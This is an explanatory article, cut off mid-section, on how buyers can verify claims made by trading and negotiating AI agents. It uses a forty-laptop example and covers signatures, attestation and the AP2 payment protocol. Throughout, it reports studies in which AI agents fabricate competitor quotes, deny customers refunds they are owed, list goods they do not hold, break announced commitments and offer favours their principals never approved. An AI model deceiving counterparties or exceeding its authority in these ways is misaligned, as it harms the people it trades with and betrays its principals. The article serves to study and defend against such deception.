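# How counterparties can verify what trading and negotiating AI agents tell them

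## What is being claimed, and why does it matter whether a falsehood is a mistake or a lie?

A transacting agent is software, built on a large language model, that buys, sells or negotiates for a person or firm, called its principal. A chatbot that only recommends a laptop does not qualify, nor does a trading program that follows fixed rules. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this kind of commerce, sets four conditions for an "autonomous financial agent": it holds assets or a means of payment over time, plans and executes transactions independently, does so without a human approving each one, and deals with outside systems, including other agents. The survey grades autonomy from level 0, where the software only advises, to level 3, where people set goals and constraints but do not oversee individual transactions.

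When two trading or negotiating agents deal with each other, the one making a claim is the speaking agent, and the one deciding whether to rely on it is the receiving agent. In a long negotiation, they swap roles with every message. Some of the claims will be false. The speaking agent's developer or principal can try to prevent this through training, instructions or monitoring, which are speaker-side controls. The receiving side can ask for evidence and decline to rely on a claim that comes without it, which is counterparty-side verification. How well either works depends a good deal on the kind of claim and why it might be false.

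### Agents already trade real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that the company ran for staff in its San Francisco office. Its Claude model interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what price. The answers became the instructions for each employee's own agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting any human. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from over 500 listed items. The employees then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

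The traders in this experiment were colleagues and volunteers, and Anthropic says it did not make the setting especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can trade, but rather weak evidence of how honestly agents would trade for people who don't know each other. Agents still made false statements. In a negotiation over a day out with an employee's dog, one agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, a falsehood with no apparent benefit to anyone. Anthropic describes details in this exchange as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

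The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that principals will catch problems afterwards. In parallel runs, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38, yet participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair.

### Five claims about forty laptops

In an invented example, a seller's agent offers a buyer's agent 40 refurbished laptops and makes five claims about the deal.

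| Claim | Type | What would make it false | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is $480 each | Commitment | The seller will not deliver at that price | The seller, by binding itself |
| The agent may sell for a named firm | Authority | The firm never gave permission, or has withdrawn it | The firm |
| The batteries tested above 90% of their original capacity | Attribute | The capacity is lower | The tester, or anyone with the laptops in hand |
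| This morning's stock check showed 40 units | Past event | The check never ran, or returned another number | The stock system |
| Another buyer has offered $500 | Private fact | No such offer exists | The seller and the other buyer |

The price differs from the other claims because it is a commitment, not a report. Whether it comes true depends on what the seller does later, and the trouble starts when the agent quotes $480 although its principal had set a floor of $520. (Some payment protocols address the equivalent problem for buyers through mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay.) A claim of authority is about the agent's relation to the firm, and the agent's own word is poor evidence for it, since an impostor would say the same thing. Genuine agents also overstep their authority. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal agents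 negotiated over work assignments in a simulated company, and 31 of 180 offered the other side favours, such as a review or a handover, that their employee had never approved.

Claims about attributes and claims about past events can look alike. "The batteries tested above 90%" reports both a test and a property of the goods, but the buyer cares about the property and can measure it on delivery. With the stock check, a buyer who visits the warehouse in the afternoon learns what is on the shelves then, not what the check returned that morning. Even a genuine record of 40 units doesn't show the current stock if ten have sold since. The buyer cannot inspect the rival bid at all, and the one outsider who could confirm it has no obvious reason to help.

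### Mistakes, lies and convenient guesses

Suppose the batteries actually hold 78% of their capacity. The seller's agent may have had no test results and written "above 90%" because listings for refurbished laptops tend to contain a sentence like that. This is a confabulated falsehood, commonly called a hallucination, because the agent made a false claim without representing it as false. Alternatively, the agent may have had the test log showing 78% and written "above 90%" to help close the sale. This is a strategic falsehood, a false claim that an agent makes because it serves the agent's goal, despite having the true facts.

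Whether a falsehood is a mistake or a lie depends on what the agent believed, and a model's own account of its beliefs can't be taken on trust. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, on which lying means stating something one believes to be false with the intention that the hearer accept it. Honesty is therefore distinct from accuracy, and a model with excellent knowledge can still be dishonest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) expresses the difference between mistakes and lies as probabilities. For simple factual questions, it defines P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), the chance of an untrue answer when the question is asked plainly, and P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the chance of an untrue answer when the model has a reason to mislead. That reason may be an explicit instruction to lie or something implicit, such as the role of a salesperson who must make the sale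 no matter what.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer something closer to a working test. They count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false, and they accept any of three grounds for attributing the belief:

- The context contains clear evidence of the truth, for instance a tool result that states it.
- The model gives the true answer once the experimenter removes the pressure or incentive to give the false one.
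- The model's training could not have succeeded unless it had absorbed the fact.

The 78% log would satisfy the first ground. One way to apply the second would be to rerun the seller's agent without a sales target and see whether it then reports 78%. These tests deliberately leave out intent, so a falsehood counts as strategic only if the claim also served the agent's goal. The first ground is broad enough that an agent would count as knowing the figure even if it had the log in its context but overlooked it.

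Some falsehoods fall between a mistake and a lie because the model fills a gap in its information with a claim that suits its goal. Suppose the agent had logs for only six of the forty laptops, all showing good readings, and wrote "above 90%" about all forty. It had no contrary reading to conceal, but an agent acting for the buyer would be very unlikely to fill the same gap with the same number.

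An experiment by Taraz and colleagues shows how many false claims can fall between a mistake and a lie. In their simulated company, two employees have privately told colleagues that they avoid working with a third, Bob, because of past harassment. Their agents therefore both seek the one task that does not involve him, while another agent keeps asking them for reasons. Of 135 agents that sought this task, 41 made false claims, typically that their employee was well suited to a task for which she had privately called herself unprepared. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those twenty then explained the doubt away, and twelve ended up treating the claim as true. The other 21 did not acknowledge the falsehood, although each had read the message that contradicted its claim. Only eight of the 41 claims were outright inventions, and most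 of the others exaggerated something real. There seems to be no clear answer to whether an agent is still lying if it has persuaded itself that a claim is true before making it. Taraz and colleagues concede that such reasoning weakens the case for deception in the strict sense, but add that it does not reduce the effect. Their figures come from one scenario, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced a claim, so the proportions may not hold in a market.

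Commercial pressure can plausibly widen the zone. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how far they moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. The models fabricated more evidence as training went on, and fabrication also increased in a house-selling game they had not been trained on. The researchers then asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, sometimes with just the case file and sometimes partway through the prosecutor's argument. The models became worse at recognising the same set of fabrications as training continued, and they did worse still in role. The newer fabrications were, if anything, more blatant. A seller's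 agent trained only to close sales might well drift the same way, towards making false claims that it no longer recognises as false.

### One loss, several causes

If the buyer would have paid $430 for a laptop with a 78% battery, then at $480 it overpays by $50 on each of 40 machines, or $2,000 in all. The buyer loses the same amount whether the agent invented the battery figure, hid the real one, or made an optimistic guess based on six good laptops.

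The buyer also sees the same words whether a false claim is a mistake or a lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, gives the example "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". A model might produce this sentence out of ignorance, out of a trained habit of agreeing with the user, or to keep the user engaged. The paper concludes that these cases differ in the best-supported explanation of the output, which cannot be determined from the output alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case with two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely as a lie. They removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A classifier that used the models' internal activations distinguished the two almost perfectly. A trading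 partner has no access to the other side's activations, and often won't have access to its reasoning either; Taraz and colleagues could not read the raw reasoning of the two commercial models in their main experiment.

A single false claim causes the buyer the same loss whether it is a mistake or a lie. Over many deals the effects may differ, because mistakes can also go against the seller, as when an agent without a log writes 85% when the truth is 95%, while lies tend to favour the seller and can concentrate on whatever the buyer does not check. A buyer deciding where to focus its checks therefore has some reason to care about the mix of mistakes and lies, even if it can never tell which kind a particular falsehood is.

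The cause of a falsehood matters to whoever builds or runs the speaking agent because different causes may need different fixes. Shi and colleagues expect better training signals and calibration to reduce misleading output that is a side effect of training. For misleading output chosen to advance a goal, they call for constraints on objectives and ways to detect when the model's goals diverge. The persuasion experiments support this distinction, at least for small models. When Wei and colleagues trained their models to detect fabrications, the models became nearly perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Penalising those strategies directly cut their number by more than half without much improving detection. Most of that reduction was in coercive tactics, while distortions of fact were harder to reduce. In the laptop example, giving the agent the battery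 log would fix a confabulated figure but wouldn't stop an agent that has read the log from misstating it. Telling an agent not to lie may not help either. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, the number making false claims stayed at about 30 in 100. The number doing so without acknowledging the falsehood rose from 9 to 16, which the researchers regard as a small effect.

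An independent tester's battery report would show 78% whether the false claim was a mistake or a lie, so the buyer would not need to know which it was. This is the main appeal of having the recipient check claims, but such checks can miss statements that are true and still mislead. "The batteries tested above 90%" could be accurate about a test from eighteen months ago. Another 66 of the 135 agents in the simulated company made no specific false claim but misled by presenting a substitute reason as the real one.

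### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Most of the technical checks rest on a few pieces of cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, requires that nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a digest chosen in advance, or find two different files with the same digest. If the seller sends the digest of a battery log on Monday and the log itself on Friday, the buyer can recompute the digest to check that the log hasn't changed, since altering even one reading would give a different digest. The check doesn't show that the readings are true, because a log the seller invented before Monday would also match its digest.

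A digital signature ties a text to a key. The signer holds a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software usually hashes the text first and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature; the recipient checks it with the public key. A valid signature gives assurance that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, that nobody has changed it since, and that the signer cannot easily deny it later. It does not by itself reveal who holds the key. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a working key pair, signs a message with it and passes the signature off as the US President's. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted body signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. (Large quantum computers would threaten the older signature schemes, and NIST's *Digital Signatures*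 page records two replacement standards, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in August 2024.)

Attestation extends the idea to the state of a machine. *RFC 9334* describes an architecture in which an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one of its examples, a bank's system refuses to transact with another system not known to be in a good state. In a common arrangement, a chip inside the machine hashes the software as it loads and signs the resulting hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Applied to the stock check, this could give the buyer reason to think that a particular inventory program was running on the seller's server, but it would not show that the program's database matched the stock on the shelves.

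All of these tools rely on signatures, which show who said something but not whether it is true. Verifiable credentials are signed statements by an issuer about a person, firm or thing. Their standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein", and leaves it to the recipient to decide which issuers to trust for which claims.

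Suppose the seller's agent signs all five of its claims. This helps a lot with the price, provided the key belongs to someone who can bind the firm, because a signed price is itself a commitment. The agent can't prove its own authority by signing, so the firm has to sign something too. The battery figure, the stock check and the rival bid remain self-reports, backed only by the agent's word. The buyer can now prove what the agent said, which would help in a dispute and might make a deliberate liar more careful. But signing doesn't check the battery figure against a battery, so an agent that had invented the figure would sign it as readily as a true one.

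## How often do trading agents state falsehoods, and how many are deliberate?

There is no general rate of falsehood for trading agents. Experiments published in 2026 give figures from zero to more than nine in ten, depending on the model, how much a lie would earn, and what the researchers counted as false. The results suggest that agents instructed to trade honestly make most of their false listings through carelessness, although the evidence for this is thin. They also suggest that when the same agents have a strong reason to mislead, some models state many falsehoods, mostly despite having the correct information.

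### Invented quotes and invented accounts

Some vivid examples come from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent spends a simulated year managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each model gets five runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 used false claims to push suppliers' prices down in a simulation. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. In fact it had bought from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier, who had meanwhile cut the price by 40%. The agent also cited competing quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 per unit for chips, which appear nowhere in the simulation's data. The business publication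 Inc. reports that Andon Labs considers such quotes entirely fabricated.

Later Claude models show no steady trend in deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all engaged in deceptive practices, such as lying about paying refunds. Of the behaviours Andon Labs had reported in those models, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less of it. Deception reappeared in Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also fabricated competitor quotes, and that it broke 11 truces with rival businesses, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

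We can't tell from these incidents whether Fable 5 misled one supplier in ten or one in a thousand. Andon Labs can use the simulation's records to establish that a quote is false, but that doesn't establish whether the agent knew. A year-long run is too long for a model to process at once, so the agent periodically condenses its history. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse at its highest effort setting because it condensed more often and so remembered less. An agent could conceivably misremember a quote for the same reason. The published examples all came up in haggling and favoured the agent, which suggests lying, but a handful of examples chosen for their interest can't settle whether the false quotes were deliberate.

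Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a small real shop in Anthropic's Project Vend, gave customers made-up payment details during the project's first phase. Confabulation explains this much better than deliberate deception, because an invented quote can win a discount, but the shop gets nothing when a customer tries to pay into an invented account. Anthropic later judged that Claudius had probably struggled because it lacked the right tools, and gave it a customer database and better inventory management for the second phase. Such tools can plausibly stop an agent from making up facts about its own shop, but they don't remove its incentive to invent a rival supplier.

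### False listings in a simulated marketplace

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) could count false claims more strictly in *BazaarBench*, because their simulated second-hand marketplace records who owns each item, its condition, and who has promised it to whom. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on a single model. They then made copies of each market's final state, assigned the same 20 agents in each copy to one of five models, and ran each copy for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe their condition truthfully. In some copies, the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. In others, they explicitly told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by listing goods they did not have.

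When agents had ordinary, honest instructions, double selling was a greater danger to buyers than false description. The five models attempted 43 false listings, of which 34 were for items the seller did not hold at the time and nine overstated an item's condition. GPT-5.4-mini accounted for 24 of these. The agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 71 times. Of the 916 deals in which a tested agent was the seller, 141 (15%) went through on the platform although the item was unavailable or worse than its listing. In 126 of those, the seller had already used the item for another sale.

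However, the count of false descriptions is probably too low, because it covers only the condition grade that a seller picks from a list of six, not what the seller writes in the description or in messages.

### Confirming that the agent knew

To call any of these falsehoods a lie, one has to establish what the agent knew, and the most direct way is to ask it beforehand. With the forty laptops, an experimenter would give the seller's agent the battery logs and ask what they show before mentioning the sale. If the agent answers 78% and later tells a buyer "above 90%", ignorance is unlikely to explain the false claim.

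*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this idea to customer service, where an agent also speaks for a firm to someone with opposing interests. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases in eight domains, including airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. Each rests on a written rule, and in 64 of them the customer is in the right. The test then runs in three steps:

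1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. A wrong answer removes the case from the count.
2. The model receives a private business objective that favours denying the customer, with no mention of lying.
3. The model talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns, after which another model, acting as judge, looks for false claims and must quote the exact words.

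Averaged over 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never or almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of its conversations. Opus 4.8's low rate is consistent with its milder record on Vending-Bench.

A model may answer correctly when asked in isolation but lose track of the policy in a long conversation. To check whether this explained the false claims, the researchers also ran the conversations without any conflicting incentive. A model that had merely lost track of the policy should make false claims about as often when it has nothing to gain, but none of the 16 models with published results for this control made them in more than 2.1% of these conversations.

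The method shows less than the headline figure suggests, because the opening question confirms only that the agent knows what the customer is owed. An agent that admits the entitlement but invents a fee or a deadline also counts as lying, although nobody checked what it knew about fees. When the researchers recalculated the rate for 15 models using only conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed, it fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. Even the lower figure isn't a clean measure of knowing denial, since it doesn't identify which statement was false. The judge also makes errors, and human annotators rejected 9.3% of the lies it had flagged in a validation sample. A more basic problem is that an agent that reads a policy correctly when it has no stake might sincerely misread it once its employer's money is at risk. The opening question can't distinguish this kind of convenient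 guess from lying.

### Reading what the agent wrote down

Another approach is to look at the reasoning an agent records before it acts. Wang and colleagues used a judge model to sort the attempts in their marketplace by whether the seller's recorded reasoning had considered the failure in question. The counts below are the sums of their figures for the five models.

| Attempt | Total | Reasoning considered it | Reasoning did not consider it | No reasoning available |
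|---|---|---|---|---|
| False listing, ordinary instructions | 43 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| False listing, told to exploit others | 1,289 | 1,110 | 170 | 9 |
| Double promise, ordinary instructions | 71 | 24 | 32 | 15 |
| Double promise, told to exploit others | 116 | 60 | 36 | 20 |

Taken at face value, the false listings under ordinary instructions were nearly all mistakes, and those under adversarial instructions were nearly all deliberate. The double promises are more mixed. One GPT-5.5 seller noted that several scheduled meetups for the same tablet created "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", then completed its side of both sales. A GPT-5.4-mini seller, by contrast, sold its only charger and then listed it again, and three buyers accepted offers on the new listing. The seller could see those accepted deals and three new offers. It made counter-offers on all three new offers,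 explaining that it needed to clear its queue.

The charger seller's false statement seems more like a mistake from having too much to keep track of than a deliberate lie. It could still count as a knowing falsehood under the broadest test in *Telling FIBS*, because the seller had evidence of its existing commitments on screen.

Recorded plans can be more informative when researchers ask for them in advance. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six classic economics games for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 96.7% of cases in this game, and in more than 96% of those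 it had already written the deviation into its private plan. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. There, it had written the deviation into its plan for only 4.5% of its broken announcements.

These are broken promises, comparable to quoting $480 for a laptop without intending to deliver at that price. They are weak evidence of how truthfully agents describe the laptop's battery. A planned false announcement is also not necessarily strategic, because a strategic falsehood is supposed to serve the agent's goal. Llama-4-Maverick broke its word in the Diner's Dilemma about as often as GPT-5.2 did, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 points per player per round, against 2.00 for GPT-5.2's. It is hard to see what Llama-4-Maverick gained from the false announcements.

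The main weakness of this approach is that an agent's written reasoning may not show why it made a claim. Shi and colleagues point out that a private plan is itself generated text, and they call their measure self-reported premeditation. They also prompted the agent to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Wang and colleagues mostly had summaries of the models' reasoning, which they warn are incomplete. Silence is particularly ambiguous, since agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company often contradicted a message they had read without acknowledging it. Some of the 41 silent false listings in the marketplace may therefore have been deliberate.

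### Changing what a lie would earn

Researchers can also vary the agent's incentive to make false claims, without examining what it knew or wrote. If false claims become much more common when they benefit the agent, ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the agent has the same facts as before.

The marketplace suits this test because every copy starts from the same saved state with the same inventories. When the instructions changed from ordinary to adversarial, attempted false listings rose from 4 to 746 for GPT-5.4, from 1 to 358 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 2 to 156 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 24 under both sets of instructions. Its number of listings for goods it did not hold also stayed the same, at 22, and its recorded reasoning never discussed ownership. A model that makes the same false claims whether or not it has a reason to is probably making mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini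 also told no scored lies under the business incentive in KnownLieBench, which suggests the same explanation.

Adversarial instructions call for false listings, so a jump in false listings is better evidence that a model follows instructions than of what it would do without them. KnownLieBench separates the two by adding a condition in which the agent is explicitly ordered to deny the entitlement and make up a reason. Under those orders, the average rate of lying rises from about 25% to about 69%. With a distrustful customer, Gemini-2.5-Flash goes from 9% under the incentive alone to 88% under orders, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro goes from 53% to 86%. A firm would therefore get few lies from Gemini-2.5-Flash unless it ordered them, but many from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the incentive alone.

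Deadlines are closer to what a real principal might impose. In the marketplace, they changed the number of false listings little (37, against 43 without deadlines) but raised double promises from 71 to 107, while deals with a tested seller grew only from 916 to 1,084. The increase in double promises looks like an effect of the incentive, but it could also come from mistakes, because an agent in a hurry has more to keep track of.

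In negotiation experiments, how often agents lie also depends on what is at stake. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with each other over cases from an MBA negotiation course. Across all the cases, Grok-4's lie rate was about 11%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini-3-Pro. Rates were often higher when the parties had only a price to settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in price haggling, while o4-mini-high's was 6% and 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators haggling over a single price have little to argue from except uncheckable stories about costs, urgency or outside quotes. The fabricated quotes on Vending-Bench fit this explanation.

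PieArena's figures are weaker evidence than KnownLieBench's that models knew their statements were false, since a lie label on a transcript doesn't confirm what the model believed. The cases being compared also differ in their facts and available arguments, as well as their stakes. Separate accuracy scores help a little in distinguishing lies from mistakes. GPT-5.2 got all its calculations right, so bad arithmetic is an unlikely source of its false statements, whereas GPT-4.1 got only 5.4% right and could easily have misstated a figure by accident. Lying was associated with slightly better results, with a one-unit gap in lie rate between two negotiators corresponding to about 3 percentage points of the surplus they were dividing.

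The main limitation of varying the incentive is that it only measures average effects. In KnownLieBench, models made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations without an incentive and in about 25% with one, so the incentive accounts for roughly nine in ten of the false claims in the second group. The comparison can't identify which claims make up the remaining tenth. It also can't show whether an agent that responded to the incentive lied or came to believe its false claim because it was convenient.

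### What the other side can tell

A trading partner cannot properly use any of these methods. The buyer's agent can ask the seller's agent what the battery logs show, but the seller's agent identifies the asker as a buyer, and its answer is one more claim to verify. Only the seller can read its agent's reasoning or rerun the agent without a sales target, and it has little reason to publish the result of a rerun.

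Knowing which model is on the other side would help a buyer somewhat, because rates of lying under the same incentive range from zero to over half. But the instructions, which the buyer doesn't see, can matter as much as the model. For GPT-5.4, the share of sales that went through with a missing or overstated item was 14% under ordinary instructions and 55% under adversarial ones. The situation matters too. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% of them in another.

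An agent's messages seem to be a poor guide to whether it is lying. In PieArena, GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest reputation scores despite its 34% lie rate. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick behaved as though other players' announcements were binding, and a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round while they earned 2.62. It did slightly worse, at −0.10, when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues conclude that the problem was its trust in what it heard, not a lack of information.

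A receiving agent has a better chance of finding out that a claim is false than of finding out why it was made, if there is something to check the claim against. The simulated customers in KnownLieBench could all look up the policy and their own record, but they were less likely to do so the more they trusted the agent. Distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most readily under the incentive, while trusting customers caught 32%. The customers' prompts set how suspicious they were, so these figures don't predict how real buyers would behave. The lookup helped because the agents had often invented a policy and the real one was on file, but it did not show why the agent had said something different.

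A buyer who checks a seller's claims over many deals might notice that the false ones all favour the seller. That would be a reason to check more, though guesses that suit the seller would produce the same pattern as lies. A supplier who is told that a competing distributor has quoted less is in a worse position, because it has no file to check the claim against and perhaps only one deal to judge by.

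## What does a signed offer prove?

If a seller's agent says of some laptops that "the price is $480 each", the buyer can ask the seller to sign an offer at that price. Once the seller signs, the laptops cost $480 because the seller has agreed to sell them for that, and the buyer no longer needs to know whether the agent looked the figure up, invented it or planned to raise it later. This works only because a price is a commitment. A supplier who hears about a rival's quote has no way to check it.

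Signing a description, such as "the batteries tested above 90%", doesn't make it true, but a buyer can sometimes get a signed commitment instead. For example, it could ask the seller to promise to refund $50 for every laptop whose battery measures below 90% on delivery. The battery figure would still be false, but the seller would have to pay back the $2,000 that the buyer overpaid. This is in effect a warranty, and its value depends on how likely the buyer is to collect on it.

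A seller can also sign an offer at $480 and then fail to deliver. But the signature proves the exact terms, which a court, a card network or a marketplace can then enforce.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google proposed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with PayPal and other firms in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025) describes the original design, in which the merchant signed a cart to guarantee that it would fulfil the order, and the user signed the cart to approve it. The current version, 0.2, keeps this idea but renames the documents and changes their rules.

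Version 0.2 of AP2 is not yet an industry standard. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that AP2 would provide part of the "initial foundation" for its own specifications. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is to review and develop AP2, so the details may well change.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the buyer's agent may buy a particular set of goods. A payment mandate shows that the agent may pay for them. It goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

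Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits the user sets in advance, such as a budget and a list of acceptable shops. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase on final terms.

When the user is present, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives roughly this sequence:

1. The shopping agent assembles a cart with the merchant. The merchant writes the terms into a checkout and signs it, which signals that it will fulfil the order.
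2. The shopping agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different cart.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the terms to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the signed payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
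5. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandate. It checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout, and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant then return signed receipts.

If the user instead wants the agent to buy later, when a price falls or tickets go on sale, the user approves open mandates at the start. These contain the public key of the one agent allowed to use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Once the merchant has signed a checkout, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones.

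The merchant and the credential provider must then also compare the final terms with every limit the user set. They have to use ordinary code for this, not a language model, and a limit the code doesn't recognise counts as a failure. If the merchant can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error and bring the user back to approve the final terms.

The "user's signature" can come from the user or from the company that provides the shopping agent. The user may sign with a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a digital payment card on a phone. Or the company may ask the user and then sign with its own key. In that case, the merchant has to trust that the company did ask, and AP2 requires the company to keep the key where the agent can't access it.

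AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in a text hijack the agent reading it. They therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker. This suits a receiving party that can't tell mistakes from lies, because the same checks apply whether an agent is confused, dishonest or hijacked.

The protection is uneven, however. Mandates pass from the buyer's side to the seller's side, and AP2 requires checks by the merchant, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, but it doesn't require the buyer's side to check the merchant's signature. A buyer who wants to hold the seller to $480 should check it anyway, and confirm that the key belongs to the seller.

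### The forty laptops at the checkout

Suppose a purchasing manager approves open mandates for 40 units of one item number, from a named seller, for at most $20,000 in total. The seller signs a checkout for 40 laptops at $480 each, which comes to $19,200. The buyer's agent signs the closed mandates. The merchant's software confirms the item, quantity and seller. The credential provider confirms the payee and amount, and the purchase goes through.

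Now suppose the seller's agent quoted $480 in the conversation, but the signed checkout lists $520. The total is $20,800, and the credential provider must reject the payment because it exceeds the limit. If the checkout lists $495, the total is $19,800 and every check passes. The mandates contain no record of the conversation, so the software cannot compare $495 with the quoted $480.

The manager could prevent this by setting the limit at exactly $19,200. The standard limits in version 0.2 restrict the total payment but not the price per item, although developers can define new limits. A manager who is present at the end would see the final total before approving it and might notice.

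The signed checkout affects the seller's five claims differently:

| Claim | Effect of the signed checkout |
|---|---|
| The price is $480 each | The seller commits to this price |
| The agent may sell for the firm | The buyer no longer needs the claim, if the firm's own key signed the checkout |
| The batteries tested above 90% | None, unless the item description repeats it, which proves only that the seller said it |
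| This morning's stock check showed 40 units | None on the claim itself, but the seller promises to supply 40 |
| Another buyer has offered $500 | None |

A signed offer clearly proves the price offered and the agent's authority to offer it, without the buyer having to trust the agent, provided the buyer can tie the signing key to the firm. That usually takes a credential from a third party.

With the stock check, the buyer gets a promise to supply the laptops instead of a true report of the seller's stock. For most purposes this is better, because the buyer mainly wants the laptops. But a seller can promise laptops it can't deliver, as the double sales in *BazaarBench* showed. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases, but it has no matching rule to stop a seller from signing two checkouts for the same 40 laptops. The second buyer could prove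 that the seller had promised the laptops but wouldn't receive them.

The battery figure and the rival bid can do the most damage, since either could be why the buyer accepts $480. The buyer would then sign willingly, and every signature would be valid. Aviv (2026) likewise concludes in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures don't ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent saw beforehand.

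If the batteries turn out to hold 78%, an adjudicator can recompute the hashes, match the receipts to the mandates and establish what each party saw at the time of sale. This would settle a dispute about the price or the item number, but for the batteries, the most useful line in the checkout may be the returns policy. A buyer who can return the laptops has less need to prove that anyone lied about them. AP2's example checkout, for a pair of sneakers, includes "30-day returns".

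A signed offer also does not guarantee that the seller will honor it. The seller must compare the incoming mandate with its *latest* checkout. If it has since replaced the $480 checkout with one at $500, a mandate for the old terms fails, and the seller returns a signed receipt with an error. The buyer can then prove that the seller offered $480 and later refused it. Whether the seller was free to withdraw the offer depends on the offer's terms and on the law, and AP2 leaves disputes to others. It would help if the checkout stated how long the offer lasts.

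### Who can trigger the signature?

Suppose the seller set a floor of $520, but its agent offered $480. The outcome depends on what the agent can get signed.

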